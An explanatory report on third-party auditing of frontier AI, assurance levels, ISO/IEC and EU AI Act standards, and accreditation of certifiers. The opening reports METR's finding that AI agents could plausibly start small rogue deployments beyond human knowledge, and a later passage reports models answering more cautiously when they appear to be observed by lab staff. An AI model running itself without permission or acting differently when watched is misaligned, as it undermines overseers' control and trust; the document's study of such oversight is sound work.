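In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that was not tied to any product release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and told it how employees used and monitored AI agents. METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

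But the study covered only this risk, and METR did not design it to hold companies firmly to account. No company had the right to approve the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn before approving the release of its confidential information, and readers would not have known. METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. METR explained that it depends on good working relationships with the companies.

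A METR team has worked inside Anthropic since October 2026, with access that in some ways goes beyond AAL-2. But METR's November study examined only how much AI was speeding up research.

Other arrangements are newer. Anthropic has engaged the consulting firm Accenture in addition to METR and SecureBio, and has signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

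In an AAL-2 audit, auditors would check most or all of a company's safety argument, repeat some of its tests, interview staff in several departments and confirm that the public gets the model they examined. The companies' recent agreements suggest that access is becoming less of an obstacle, but the estimate that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 still looks somewhat optimistic.

### One claim at each level

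Suppose a developer tests a chatbot with a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, then claims that "the deployed model has the safeguards we tested". To check the claim, an auditor has to find out whether the public is using the same model and filter, with the same settings.

At AAL-1, the auditor tests the chatbot through an API with the filter on and then off, to check that the filter blocks what the developer says it blocks. The auditor also reads the developer's description of the system, interviews the head of safety and gets a signed statement that the public version is identical to the one tested. After a few weeks, the auditor can report finding no sign of a difference, but will probably not discover an error in the signed statement.

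At AAL-2, the auditor looks for direct evidence that the tested version matches the one the public uses. One method is to send the same questions to both many times and compare the patterns in the answers. It makes sense to do this from ordinary customer accounts. Krywko reports that Transluce found models change their behaviour according to who appears to be using them and tend to answer AI-lab employees more cautiously, although the average effect was small.

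The AAL-2 auditor also compares a sample of the company's records with its rules. Suppose engineers have changed the chatbot's settings 400 times since the test, and four of those changes skipped a required safety check. An auditor who examines 40 changes chosen at random has about a 65% chance of seeing none of the four. Testing the public service has similar limits. If one request in 50 goes to a version without the filter, an auditor who sends 100 test requests has about a 13% chance of missing it, and one who sends 300 will almost always find it. But if the unfiltered version serves only one corporate customer, no number of requests from ordinary accounts will reach it.

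An AAL-3 auditor would find that customer's version, because the auditor can see every model the company runs. Software continuously compares the live settings with the tested ones and raises an alert when they differ. The auditor also accounts for the company's computing power to check that no unlisted version is running. This works as long as nobody has tampered with the monitoring software.

At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that someone may have tried to deceive them. Chips produce cryptographic evidence of what they are running, and several separate teams check it. Inspectors arrive at data centres unannounced and take some of the hardware apart to look for tampering. Other specialists test whether they can get around these checks. Much of the technology for this is not ready for frontier-sized systems.

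An auditor could confirm the claim at any of these levels without establishing that the safeguards are effective. The filter the public gets may be the same one the developer tested and still be easy to evade, so its effectiveness needs separate evidence.

### What an audit report contains and when it lapses

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, its assurance level, the auditors' conclusions and reservations, the reasoning behind them, and recommended fixes for any problems. The scope should list what the auditors left out and why, for instance because the company refused them access. Refusal without a good reason should count against the company, as it can in financial auditing. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach similar conclusions.

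The company can correct errors and respond to the preliminary conclusions, and the final record should include its objections and the auditors' answers where appropriate. The company can also fix faults before the report is published. This is good for safety, but a clean report may then follow a bad first inspection, and readers will only know this if the report lists the faults the company fixed.

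Directors, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, which the company could write if the auditor confirmed that it was fair.

The report should also state the conditions its conclusions depend on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the system. For the invented chatbot, the auditor might write that the conclusion applies to the current model with the current filter and no web access. It would lapse after six months, or sooner if the company replaced the model, weakened the filter or connected a new tool. In one version of this, which Brundage and colleagues call "live certification", someone keeps an up-to-date record of the conditions, and a material change leads to a warning or a downgrade until auditors have reviewed it. Certifiers in information security and aviation already do something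 similar.

It is hard to decide which changes are material enough to invalidate an audit's conclusions. Financial auditors have established ways to judge whether an error is big enough to matter, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI, such as a threshold for how much a model's abilities must improve before an audit needs redoing. If small changes invalidate a conclusion, it may lapse every week and people will stop paying attention. If only very large changes do, readers may rely on a report about a system that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues want companies to warn auditors of upcoming changes. At AAL-1, which has no continuous monitoring, auditors have little other way of finding out about them.

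### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

The assurance levels describe how deeply auditors should look, but they give little help with what to ask in an interview or how to grade the answers. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University present working tools for this, designed for AI systems in general. They use "audit" only for checking a system's results, usually after launch, and call their broader process "assurance", though Brundage and colleagues would call much of it auditing.

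The process has four tools. A *responsibility assignment matrix* sets out who should do what at each stage of a system's life, from deciding whether it is worth building to monitoring it in use. It includes executives, designers, developers, users and the people the system affects. An *interview protocol* gives the assessor questions for each of these groups, to find out whether they met their responsibilities. A *maturity matrix* describes good practice at every stage, so the assessor can grade both how people built the system and how well it turned out. A *report template*, adapted from accounting, has space for recommended improvements.

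Kim and colleagues tried the process on two systems, one that a large private company used to label business documents and one that a government agency used to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the process is usable in different kinds of organisation and can identify problems specific to a system. They also learned that assessors need some flexibility in how they apply it, and that the timing of an assessment matters.

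This trial was small, and the researchers ran it themselves. It does not show whether an outside assessor could use the tools equally well, or whether two assessors would give the same system the same grades. The six experts judged how usable and effective the tools seemed, which is weaker evidence than results from using them over many assessments. Kim and colleagues did not compare assessors using the tools with assessors working without them, and they accept that a one-off audit might find similar problems. They also did not test whether better processes lead to better systems, and they call for larger and longer studies. Neither trial involved a frontier developer, so it remains unclear how well the tools would work for rapidly changing models or for weights that a foreign government might want to steal.

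### Internal audit

Kim and colleagues designed their tools for outsiders but think companies could also use them to examine themselves. Some companies have an internal audit team that is partly independent of the people who build products. Brundage and colleagues do not consider such teams independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own, since they still work for the company. But internal teams can easily get information that outsiders may lack.

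Internal auditors can check every release at the time and keep good records for outside auditors to sample later. This should make the outside audit cheaper and more thorough, but only if the outside auditors repeat some of the checks themselves, as an AAL-2 audit requires. If they only read the internal team's reports, they will miss whatever that team overlooked or chose to leave out.

### Cost, confidentiality and box-ticking

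Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year. They made these estimates before anyone had completed an audit labelled AAL-2. METR's assessments don't provide a market price either. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for them, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

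These sums are small for a company that trains frontier models, but they would be a greater burden for a new entrant. Brundage and colleagues want nearly every frontier developer audited, so that careful ones do not bear the cost alone. They expect automation to make some of the work cheaper, though auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow.

A shortage of experts may be a bigger obstacle than money. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could subcontract work to specialist firms and academic researchers. That would make more experts available, but a team drawn from many organisations is harder to coordinate, and it is less clear who is responsible for mistakes.

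Developers also worry that auditors will leak their secrets or carry ideas from one client to another. Companies planning a merger face the same problem and use "clean teams", whose members can see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. AI developers could do the same, or divide the most sensitive material among several auditors. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried a technical approach with Anthropic and the UK AISI, running tests inside protected hardware that keeps each side's secrets from the other. So far they have done this only on small systems that no customer uses. A *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical method of proving a statement about private data without revealing anything else, might eventually let a company show that its system has a certain property, but it still takes too much computing power to be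 practical at this scale.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests that auditors can see sensitive material despite confidentiality, but readers of METR's November study could not see most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that the company will not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that decisions about redaction would nonetheless be political and commercial. Brundage and colleagues want arbitrators to settle disputes over redaction, which would take the final decision away from the company.

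Audits can also turn into box-ticking. Once companies know what auditors measure, they may improve their results without reducing the risk, and a fixed checklist can be out of date within months. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A company might pass a shallow audit and use the result to deflect criticism or defend itself in court.

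Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals of an audit stable while letting the methods change. To make audits harder to game, auditors would choose their own tests, keep them secret from the company and widen the investigation if they found something unexpected. They could also plant distinctive data in their test sets to reveal later whether a developer had trained a model on them. But the more freedom auditors have, the easier it is for a company to find a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want a non-profit body, with government-approved standards, to inspect the auditors' work.

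Auditors need criteria to judge a company against, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted set for frontier AI is detailed enough and that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards. Auditors therefore have to rely heavily on the company's own policies. A developer that promises to test every model for ten specific dangers can fail its audit by missing one, but an auditor has almost nothing to check if the developer promises only to "take safety seriously."

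## How standards for AI are written and why they lag

An auditor can judge a company better against a detailed standard than against the company's own vague promises. ISO and IEC write many of the international standards for AI through a joint committee called SC 42. Countries take part through their national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, which appoint the experts who draft the text. These experts are usually paid by their employers, not by ISO.

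Every draft goes through much the same stages.

| Stage | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start, and several must offer experts | 12 weeks |
| Working drafts | A working group writes and rewrites the text | Six months to a year |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment, and the group answers each comment | Two to four months a round |
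| Enquiry | National bodies vote on a complete draft and can still ask for changes | 12 weeks, then months of revision |
| Final vote | National bodies accept or reject the text; ISO can skip this stage if the enquiry led to no technical changes | Eight weeks |
| Publication and review | ISO and IEC sell the standard, and members later decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it | Review within five years |

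The whole process often takes 18 to 36 months, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Voting takes up only part of that time. Much of the rest is spent on comments, because the working group has to answer each one, and a change that satisfies one country may lead another to object.

Work can also start late. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) lists a standard for evaluating large language models among the newly approved projects in February 2026. That was more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. At the usual pace, the standard will come out between August 2027 and early 2029.

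By then the products may have changed. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, point out that ChatGPT got a new underlying model, the ability to read images and a built-in image generator in less than a year. They doubt that a standard would still be sufficient a year after it was written, and propose a permanent board to keep audit standards current. Standards that list dangerous abilities to test for go out of date faster than standards that set out a method for calculating an error rate from a sample.

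### Who sits in the room

Helping to write standards means reading long drafts and attending meetings for years. ITU reports that civil-society groups, small companies and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to do this. It says Big Tech staff attend meetings for up to 80 hours a week, presumably a combined total for several people, and thinks this gives them disproportionate influence.

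In June 2021 two of the EU's recognised standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that a few large companies dominated the work. It took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The European Commission replied in February 2026 that civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts.

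That figure comes from a spring 2025 survey, which 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered. Both sides could be right, because the complaint was about influence, which a count of people doesn't measure. An academic who joins one call a month counts as much in the survey as an engineer who drafts text full-time.

Outsiders cannot easily check who is right. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. A code of conduct forbids participants from revealing the identity or employer of anyone who speaks in a meeting without that person's consent. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted CEN and CENELEC to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude the companies that make AI and much of the technical expertise.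 On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, still asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The EU pays some of the groups that could not otherwise afford to attend. Its grants for standards work of all kinds average €1.65 million a year for small-business representatives, €1.37 million for consumer representatives, €833,000 for environmental groups and €366,000 for trade unions. The funding gives these groups some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management. The environmental coalition, however, seems mostly to watch the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

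### Management, product and test-method standards

A management standard describes how an organisation should run itself, for example by putting a named person in charge of each risk. A product standard sets requirements for the system itself, such as a maximum error rate. A test-method standard, like CDEI's measurement standards, covers only how to measure a property. For example, the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks.

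ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management standard. A company that wants to meet it must:

- decide which parts of its business and which AI activities the system covers;
- adopt an AI policy, backed by senior managers, and assign responsibilities;
- assess the risks of its AI and the possible effects on individuals and society;
- choose measures to deal with those risks, compare them with a list of 38 in an annex, and justify leaving any out;
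- train staff, keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds.

Certifiers, who have a standard of their own in ISO/IEC 42006, check whether the company does these things.

A company can meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 and still sell a dangerous model. Suppose a developer examines the risk that its chatbot will help someone build a weapon, and decides that one harmful answer in a hundred attempts is acceptable. It records the decision, trains its staff and reviews the matter every year. The developer could still get its certificate, because the standard lets companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk and has no limit on harmful answers. The certificate would cover how the company manages AI, within the scope the company chose, and would remain valid when the company released a new model. It would still help a later auditor, who could expect to find records and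 somebody responsible for them.

The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as the quality-management standard for the EU's AI law and ruled it unsuitable. It found basic differences in the two systems' purposes and definitions of "risk". ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a lost contract or a missed opportunity, while the EU law defines it as the probability and severity of harm.

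### How the EU's AI Act relies on standards

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies many of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assist the police or form part of a medical device. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act gives little detail on how much of each is enough. It follows the approach EU product laws have used since 1985, in which lawmakers set the essential requirements and standards bodies work out the technical details.

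A standard that fills in such details is called a *harmonised standard*. The Commission requests it, CEN and CENELEC write it, and the Commission reviews it against the law. If the Commission approves, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities treat its system as meeting the legal duties the standard covers. Providers may comply in another way, but they then have to show that their system meets those duties. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI and concluded that efficient compliance with the Act depends on harmonised standards.

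The presumption extends only to the duties that a standard covers. The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, deals with quality management. A provider that follows it still has to show by other means that its system is accurate and robust, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the standard "changes everything". As a management standard, it also has some of the same limits as ISO/IEC 42001. The standards that the Commission requested are for high-risk systems and are not designed to test, for example, whether a frontier model can help with a cyberattack.

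When the Commission reviews a standard, it checks that the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that others can repeat the tests and verify the results objectively. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. The Commission can refuse to approve a standard, but says it cannot interfere in the technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements.

If the standards bodies turn down a request, miss the deadline or produce something inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write *common specifications* itself, which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write any because it valued the consensus behind standards. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

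### The record of delay

The Commission first requested the standards in 2023. Adam Leon Smith wrote in a newsletter that they were due by August 2025, a year before the first high-risk duties were supposed to begin. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed every draft and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, what each standard covered and how the standards fitted together.

EN 18286 was the first standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC opened the enquiry on 30 October 2025. In January 2026 the draft failed to win enough support, by country or by population, and it drew 1,288 comments. The committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London to deal with disputed responses to the comments. The final vote closed on 11 June (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October,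 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was about three years after the first request.

Other drafts are further behind. The dates below come from CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entries for *prEN 18286*, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1* ("prEN" marks a draft European standard).

| Standard | Subject | Enquiry due | Enquiry began | Publication |
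|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | September 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | August 2025 | May 2026 | Forecast for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | February 2025 | May 2026 | Forecast for May 2027 |

The draft on risk management also reached the enquiry stage in May 2026. At the start of that year, JTC 21 was still revising its drafts on bias and on data quality, and hoped to send them to the Commission by mid-June, before any enquiry.

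In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, blames late standards and guidance, as well as member states that were slow to set up the necessary authorities. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, six days before the first duties would have started. The new dates are:

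- 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring software;
- 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The postponement could last much longer for some products. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt from the duties unless its maker later changes the design significantly. A company that has sold a single unit by then can go on selling the same model. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 may therefore never have to comply, as long as its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

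The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. EN 18286 took legal effect about three months after adoption. If the logging standard comes out in May 2027 and takes as long to gain legal effect, providers of hiring software will have about three months to apply it before their duties begin.

### Turning "an appropriate level of robustness" into a test

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level" of robustness, which roughly means that they keep working properly when their inputs are imperfect or conditions change. Like the invented company's claim about weapons requests, the requirement is too vague to test as written.

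Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and decides which ones a recruiter will see. The authors of a standard first have to list the disturbances that the software should withstand. An application might arrive as a blurred scan or contain spelling mistakes. They then need a measure, such as the share of applications for which the decision changes when somebody introduces the disturbance and alters nothing else. Finally they need a sample size and a limit. The requirement might read:

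> For each listed disturbance, the provider shall alter at least 3,000 randomly chosen applications and count the decisions that change. The upper 95% confidence limit on the share of changed decisions shall not exceed 2%.

An assessor can test this. If spelling mistakes change 45 decisions out of 3,000, the rate is 1.5% and the upper limit is about 1.9%, so the software passes. In a smaller sample of 400 applications, six changed decisions would also give a rate of 1.5%, but the upper limit would be about 2.9%, so the assessor could not rule out a true rate above 2%.

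Statisticians can say how to draw the sample and calculate the limit, and engineers can say what a realistic blurred scan looks like. ISO/IEC 24029-3 should help with such questions. But no statistical method can show that 2% is the right limit. If 100,000 people apply for jobs through the software and all of them make a few spelling mistakes, a rate of 2% means 2,000 get a different decision because of their spelling. A stricter limit would protect more applicants, but would cost the provider more and might keep smaller companies out of the market.

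Choosing which disturbances to list is also a political decision. Most people would agree that a blurred scan should make no difference. Whether spelling mistakes should matter is harder to decide, because an employer hiring a proofreader has good reason to care about them.

Applying the limit to each group separately can change the result. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 applicants were writing in a second language, and spelling mistakes changed the decision for 18 of them, or 6%, compared with 27 of the other 2,700, or 1%. The software still passes, because the total is 45, or 1.5%, but it would fail if the standard applied the 2% limit to each group. The provider would also need a much larger sample to test small groups reliably, and might have to collect sensitive information about applicants.

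Committees can avoid these arguments by requiring the provider to "set and justify" its own limit. This makes agreement easier, especially for a standard covering both hiring software and medical devices, which could hardly share one figure. But an assessor would then mostly be checking the provider against a number the provider chose. If the committee sets the figure, experts whose employers the public cannot identify decide how much protection job applicants get. JTC 21 planned to send its draft on accuracy and robustness to the Commission in about February 2026.

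### Faster routes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can work faster because it writes its guidance itself. It asks for public comments but does not need national bodies to vote. Its best-known AI document, the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is mainly about how an organisation works and sets no pass mark for a model.

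In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. As of August 2026, NIST was revising the framework but had not replaced version 1.0. Because NIST can publish without waiting for consensus, it can change direction when the government does, whereas no single government could order such a change to an ISO standard.

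NIST has also published more specialised guidance, sometimes at a very early stage. In July 2024 it issued a generative AI companion to the framework. It then released a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity to share its current thinking and invite comments until 30 January 2026. In April 2026 it published only a concept note for guidance on AI in energy, water and transport, as Tech Jack Solutions reported. NIST has also experimented with "zero drafts", which it prepares with public input and then offers to standards bodies as a starting point.

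Companies and assessors can use an early draft years before a formal standard could be ready, but the draft can also become authoritative before many people have had a chance to object. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that the framework could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and for people suing companies.

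Industry groups can move quickly too, because they choose their own members. The Frontier Model Forum's descriptions of its members' practices and the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 both appeared without national votes. ITU warns that a patchwork of unofficial frameworks leads to inconsistency and lets companies pick whichever suits them. The EU's codes of practice for AI are another alternative to formal standards, but following one does not give a company a presumption of conformity.

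CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the formal process. In October 2025 they asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the enquiry went well, and to leave any enquiry comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls these measures exceptional and temporary. It stresses that the working groups would still see every draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

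These safeguards are weaker than they sound. Experts who are already active tend to be the ones whose employers can spare them. A small organisation that first reads a draft at the enquiry can comment on it, but if the draft passes, those comments will not affect the version that companies first use. For example, if EN 18286 had passed its enquiry, the committee could have published the standard and put off dealing with 1,288 comments. Because the draft failed, the committee had to deal with them first. The final vote closed less than five months after the enquiry did, a short delay compared with the two years or more before the enquiry began.

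## How certifiers and auditors are themselves checked

A company that wants to show it meets ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, hires a certifier to check whether it does. A national accreditation body usually examines the certifier, because a certificate is worth little if nobody has checked the certifier that issued it. Accreditation bodies from other countries examine the national body, and an international agreement helps certificates issued in one country be accepted in another.

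| Subject | Checker | Main rules | What the checker looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Certifier, such as BSI (the British Standards Institution) | ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, risk assessments, records and a sample of what staff do |
| Certifier | National accreditation body, such as UKAS | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 | Independence, auditors' qualifications, procedures and some audits in progress |
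| National accreditation body | Staff of accreditation bodies in other countries | ISO/IEC 17011 | Its management and some of its assessments in progress |
| Regional group of accreditation bodies | A worldwide association of accreditation bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 and the association's own rules | How the group runs its reviews of members |

Only the certifier examines the company, and it looks mainly at how the company manages its AI. Everyone further up examines other examiners.

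### What a certifier has to do

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system, from quality to energy use. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI (ISO, 2025). NABCB, India's accreditation body, includes both sets of rules in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form on which certifiers show how they meet each clause.

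Certifiers may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". They can point out a weakness but not recommend a particular solution. If a client has taken advice from a business connected to the certifier, the usual remedy is to wait two years before certifying the client.

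Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, a year of work related to AI systems, 24 hours of relevant training and some supervised audits. Team leaders are supposed to have learned from somebody who has conducted three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Such people are scarce in a new field, so for about two years after publication, experience of information-security audits counts instead. One year of AI work is little preparation for judging whether a frontier developer has overlooked a serious risk, but the team as a whole must understand the kinds of AI it audits and can bring in technical experts.

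The first audit has two stages. Auditors begin by reading the company's documents to see whether it is ready, and then check whether staff do what the documents describe. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate. The company must correct any major fault before the certificate is issued, but the certifier can accept a plan for correcting a minor one. Auditors return at least once a year and repeat the full assessment in the third year.

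Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the company will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot do the job properly without that material, the audit may not go ahead until the company provides access. On paper, this puts certifiers in a stronger position than the model evaluators who have had to accept whatever access a developer offered. But each certifier decides for itself what it needs to see, and a company that dislikes the decision can approach another certifier.

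The certificate must state that it does not authorise product labelling, and the company may not put the certifier's mark on its products. Outsiders can ask whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but the audit report is confidential. The university that wanted to license the invented chatbot could confirm that the developer had a certificate, but would learn what faults the auditors had found only if the developer chose to tell it.

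### How an accreditation body checks a certifier

An accreditation body reviews the certifier's procedures and then sends assessors to watch some of its audits, a practice called witnessing. Accreditation bodies had to start before the AI rules were final. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes how the Standards Council of Canada accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, MHM Advisory, using a draft of ISO/IEC 42006. The Council had already run a pilot to learn what evidence auditors should ask for. One lesson was that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general". For higher-risk uses, the Council thinks certifiers should combine it with a sector-specific scheme that adds testable criteria and sampling rules, as food-safety certification does.

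UKAS also ran a pilot, with seven certifiers in a first group and 12 in a second. In November 2025 it accredited BSI, the first to finish. The pilot is now over and UKAS's ordinary operations team handles new applications, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

Witnessing covers only a small sample of a certifier's work. If one in ten of its audits is careless and the accreditation body watches three at random, the chance of seeing a careless one is only 27%. In practice the chance is probably lower, because auditors take more care when watched.

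A company can also use a certifier that no accreditation body has examined. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory told Sartoretto's organisation that some firms offer cheap certificates of this kind. Costa sells accredited certificates, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but nobody independent has checked such firms' competence or impartiality. A buyer who sees only "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" cannot tell the two kinds apart, and needs to find out who issued the certificate and whether an accreditation body recognises that firm for this standard.

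### Accreditation bodies review each other

In Europe, accreditation bodies belong to the European co-operation for Accreditation (EA). Forty-four of its 47 members have signed an agreement to accept each other's work, and each signatory must pass a peer review, normally every four years. Reviewers read the accreditation body's documents, visit its offices and watch its staff assess certifiers or laboratories. A small group studies the reviewers' report and makes a recommendation to a council on which every signatory has a vote.

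According to EA's *MLA Report 2025* (2026), reviewers carried out 17 evaluations in 2025 and found 106 failures to meet requirements, or about six per evaluation. EA suspended no accreditation bodies that year. From 2021 to 2025, it carried out 85 evaluations and recorded one suspension. Suspensions may be rare because accreditation bodies usually correct their faults in time. Reviewers may also be lenient because they work for other accreditation bodies, which will be reviewed themselves. The European Commission observes the council's meetings, which should discourage obvious favours, but it has no vote.

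These reviews are not specific to AI. In 2025, EA's members had about 1,258 accreditations in force for certifiers of management systems, covering subjects such as quality and environmental management as well as AI. Reviewers can easily examine a country's accreditation body without watching an AI audit. A problem they miss can affect other countries, because public authorities in the European Economic Area have to accept certificates from certifiers accredited by any national body that has passed.

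EA is itself reviewed. On 1 January 2026 a single worldwide association, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), replaced two others, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. EA (2026) reported that Global ACI would re-evaluate it in the second half of the year. EA's president chairs one of Global ACI's committees, and other EA officers hold senior positions on others, so at the top level the profession is reviewing itself. Governments can still refuse to rely on the result, and Global ACI's proposed constitution gives national law precedence over its requirements.

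### What recognition across borders covers

UKAS sums up the aim of international recognition as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". IAF's *Scopes* describes two degrees of recognition. It calls certificates "equally reliable" when the certifiers meet the same general rules, such as ISO/IEC 17021-1, and "equivalent" when the certified companies also meet the same standard and the international agreement lists that standard.

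IAF's final list before it closed includes the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 but not ISO/IEC 42001. APAC (2026), the Asia-Pacific counterpart of EA, includes AI management systems among its schemes, and Global ACI may have added ISO/IEC 42001 since taking over from IAF. Until that is clear, a buyer should not assume that every country's accreditation body treats two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates as equivalent.

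This may be one reason why BSI has three accreditations for the same work. BSI (2025) announced that it had British and Dutch accreditation, and BSI (2026) announced an American one. Having all three may also help with marketing, since customers tend to recognise their own country's accreditation body.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires outside assessment of some high-risk systems. Normally, only a notified body, which is an organisation a member state has designated for this purpose, may carry out the assessment.

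Most high-risk systems do not need one. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, companies that make software for hiring, credit scoring or marking exams assess it themselves, even though the Act classes it as high-risk. Notified bodies are for two main groups:

- biometric systems, such as face recognition, if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards or if those standards do not exist;
- AI in products that already need a notified body under other EU laws, such as many medical devices.

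If the police or immigration authorities are going to use a biometric system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

The rule for biometrics makes the delay in standards more serious. EN 18286, the first standard that CEN and CENELEC adopted for the Act, covers only quality management. If the standards on accuracy and robustness are not available by December 2027, when the duties begin, makers of biometric systems will not be able to assess their own systems and will all need a notified body at about the same time.

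To become a notified body, a firm applies to the notifying authority in its own country. The application describes the kinds of AI the firm wants to assess and normally includes a certificate from the national accreditation body. The firm has to show that it has competent staff, protects confidential information, carries liability insurance and is independent of the companies it will assess. It may not advise them. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object, or two months if the firm has no accreditation certificate. The authority then monitors the firm and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

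Notified bodies can look more closely at a system than an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier normally would. For a biometric system, they examine the provider's quality management and technical documents, and they can see the data used for training and testing. If the provider's tests are inadequate, they run their own. They can also demand access to the trained model, but only after other reasonable means have failed.

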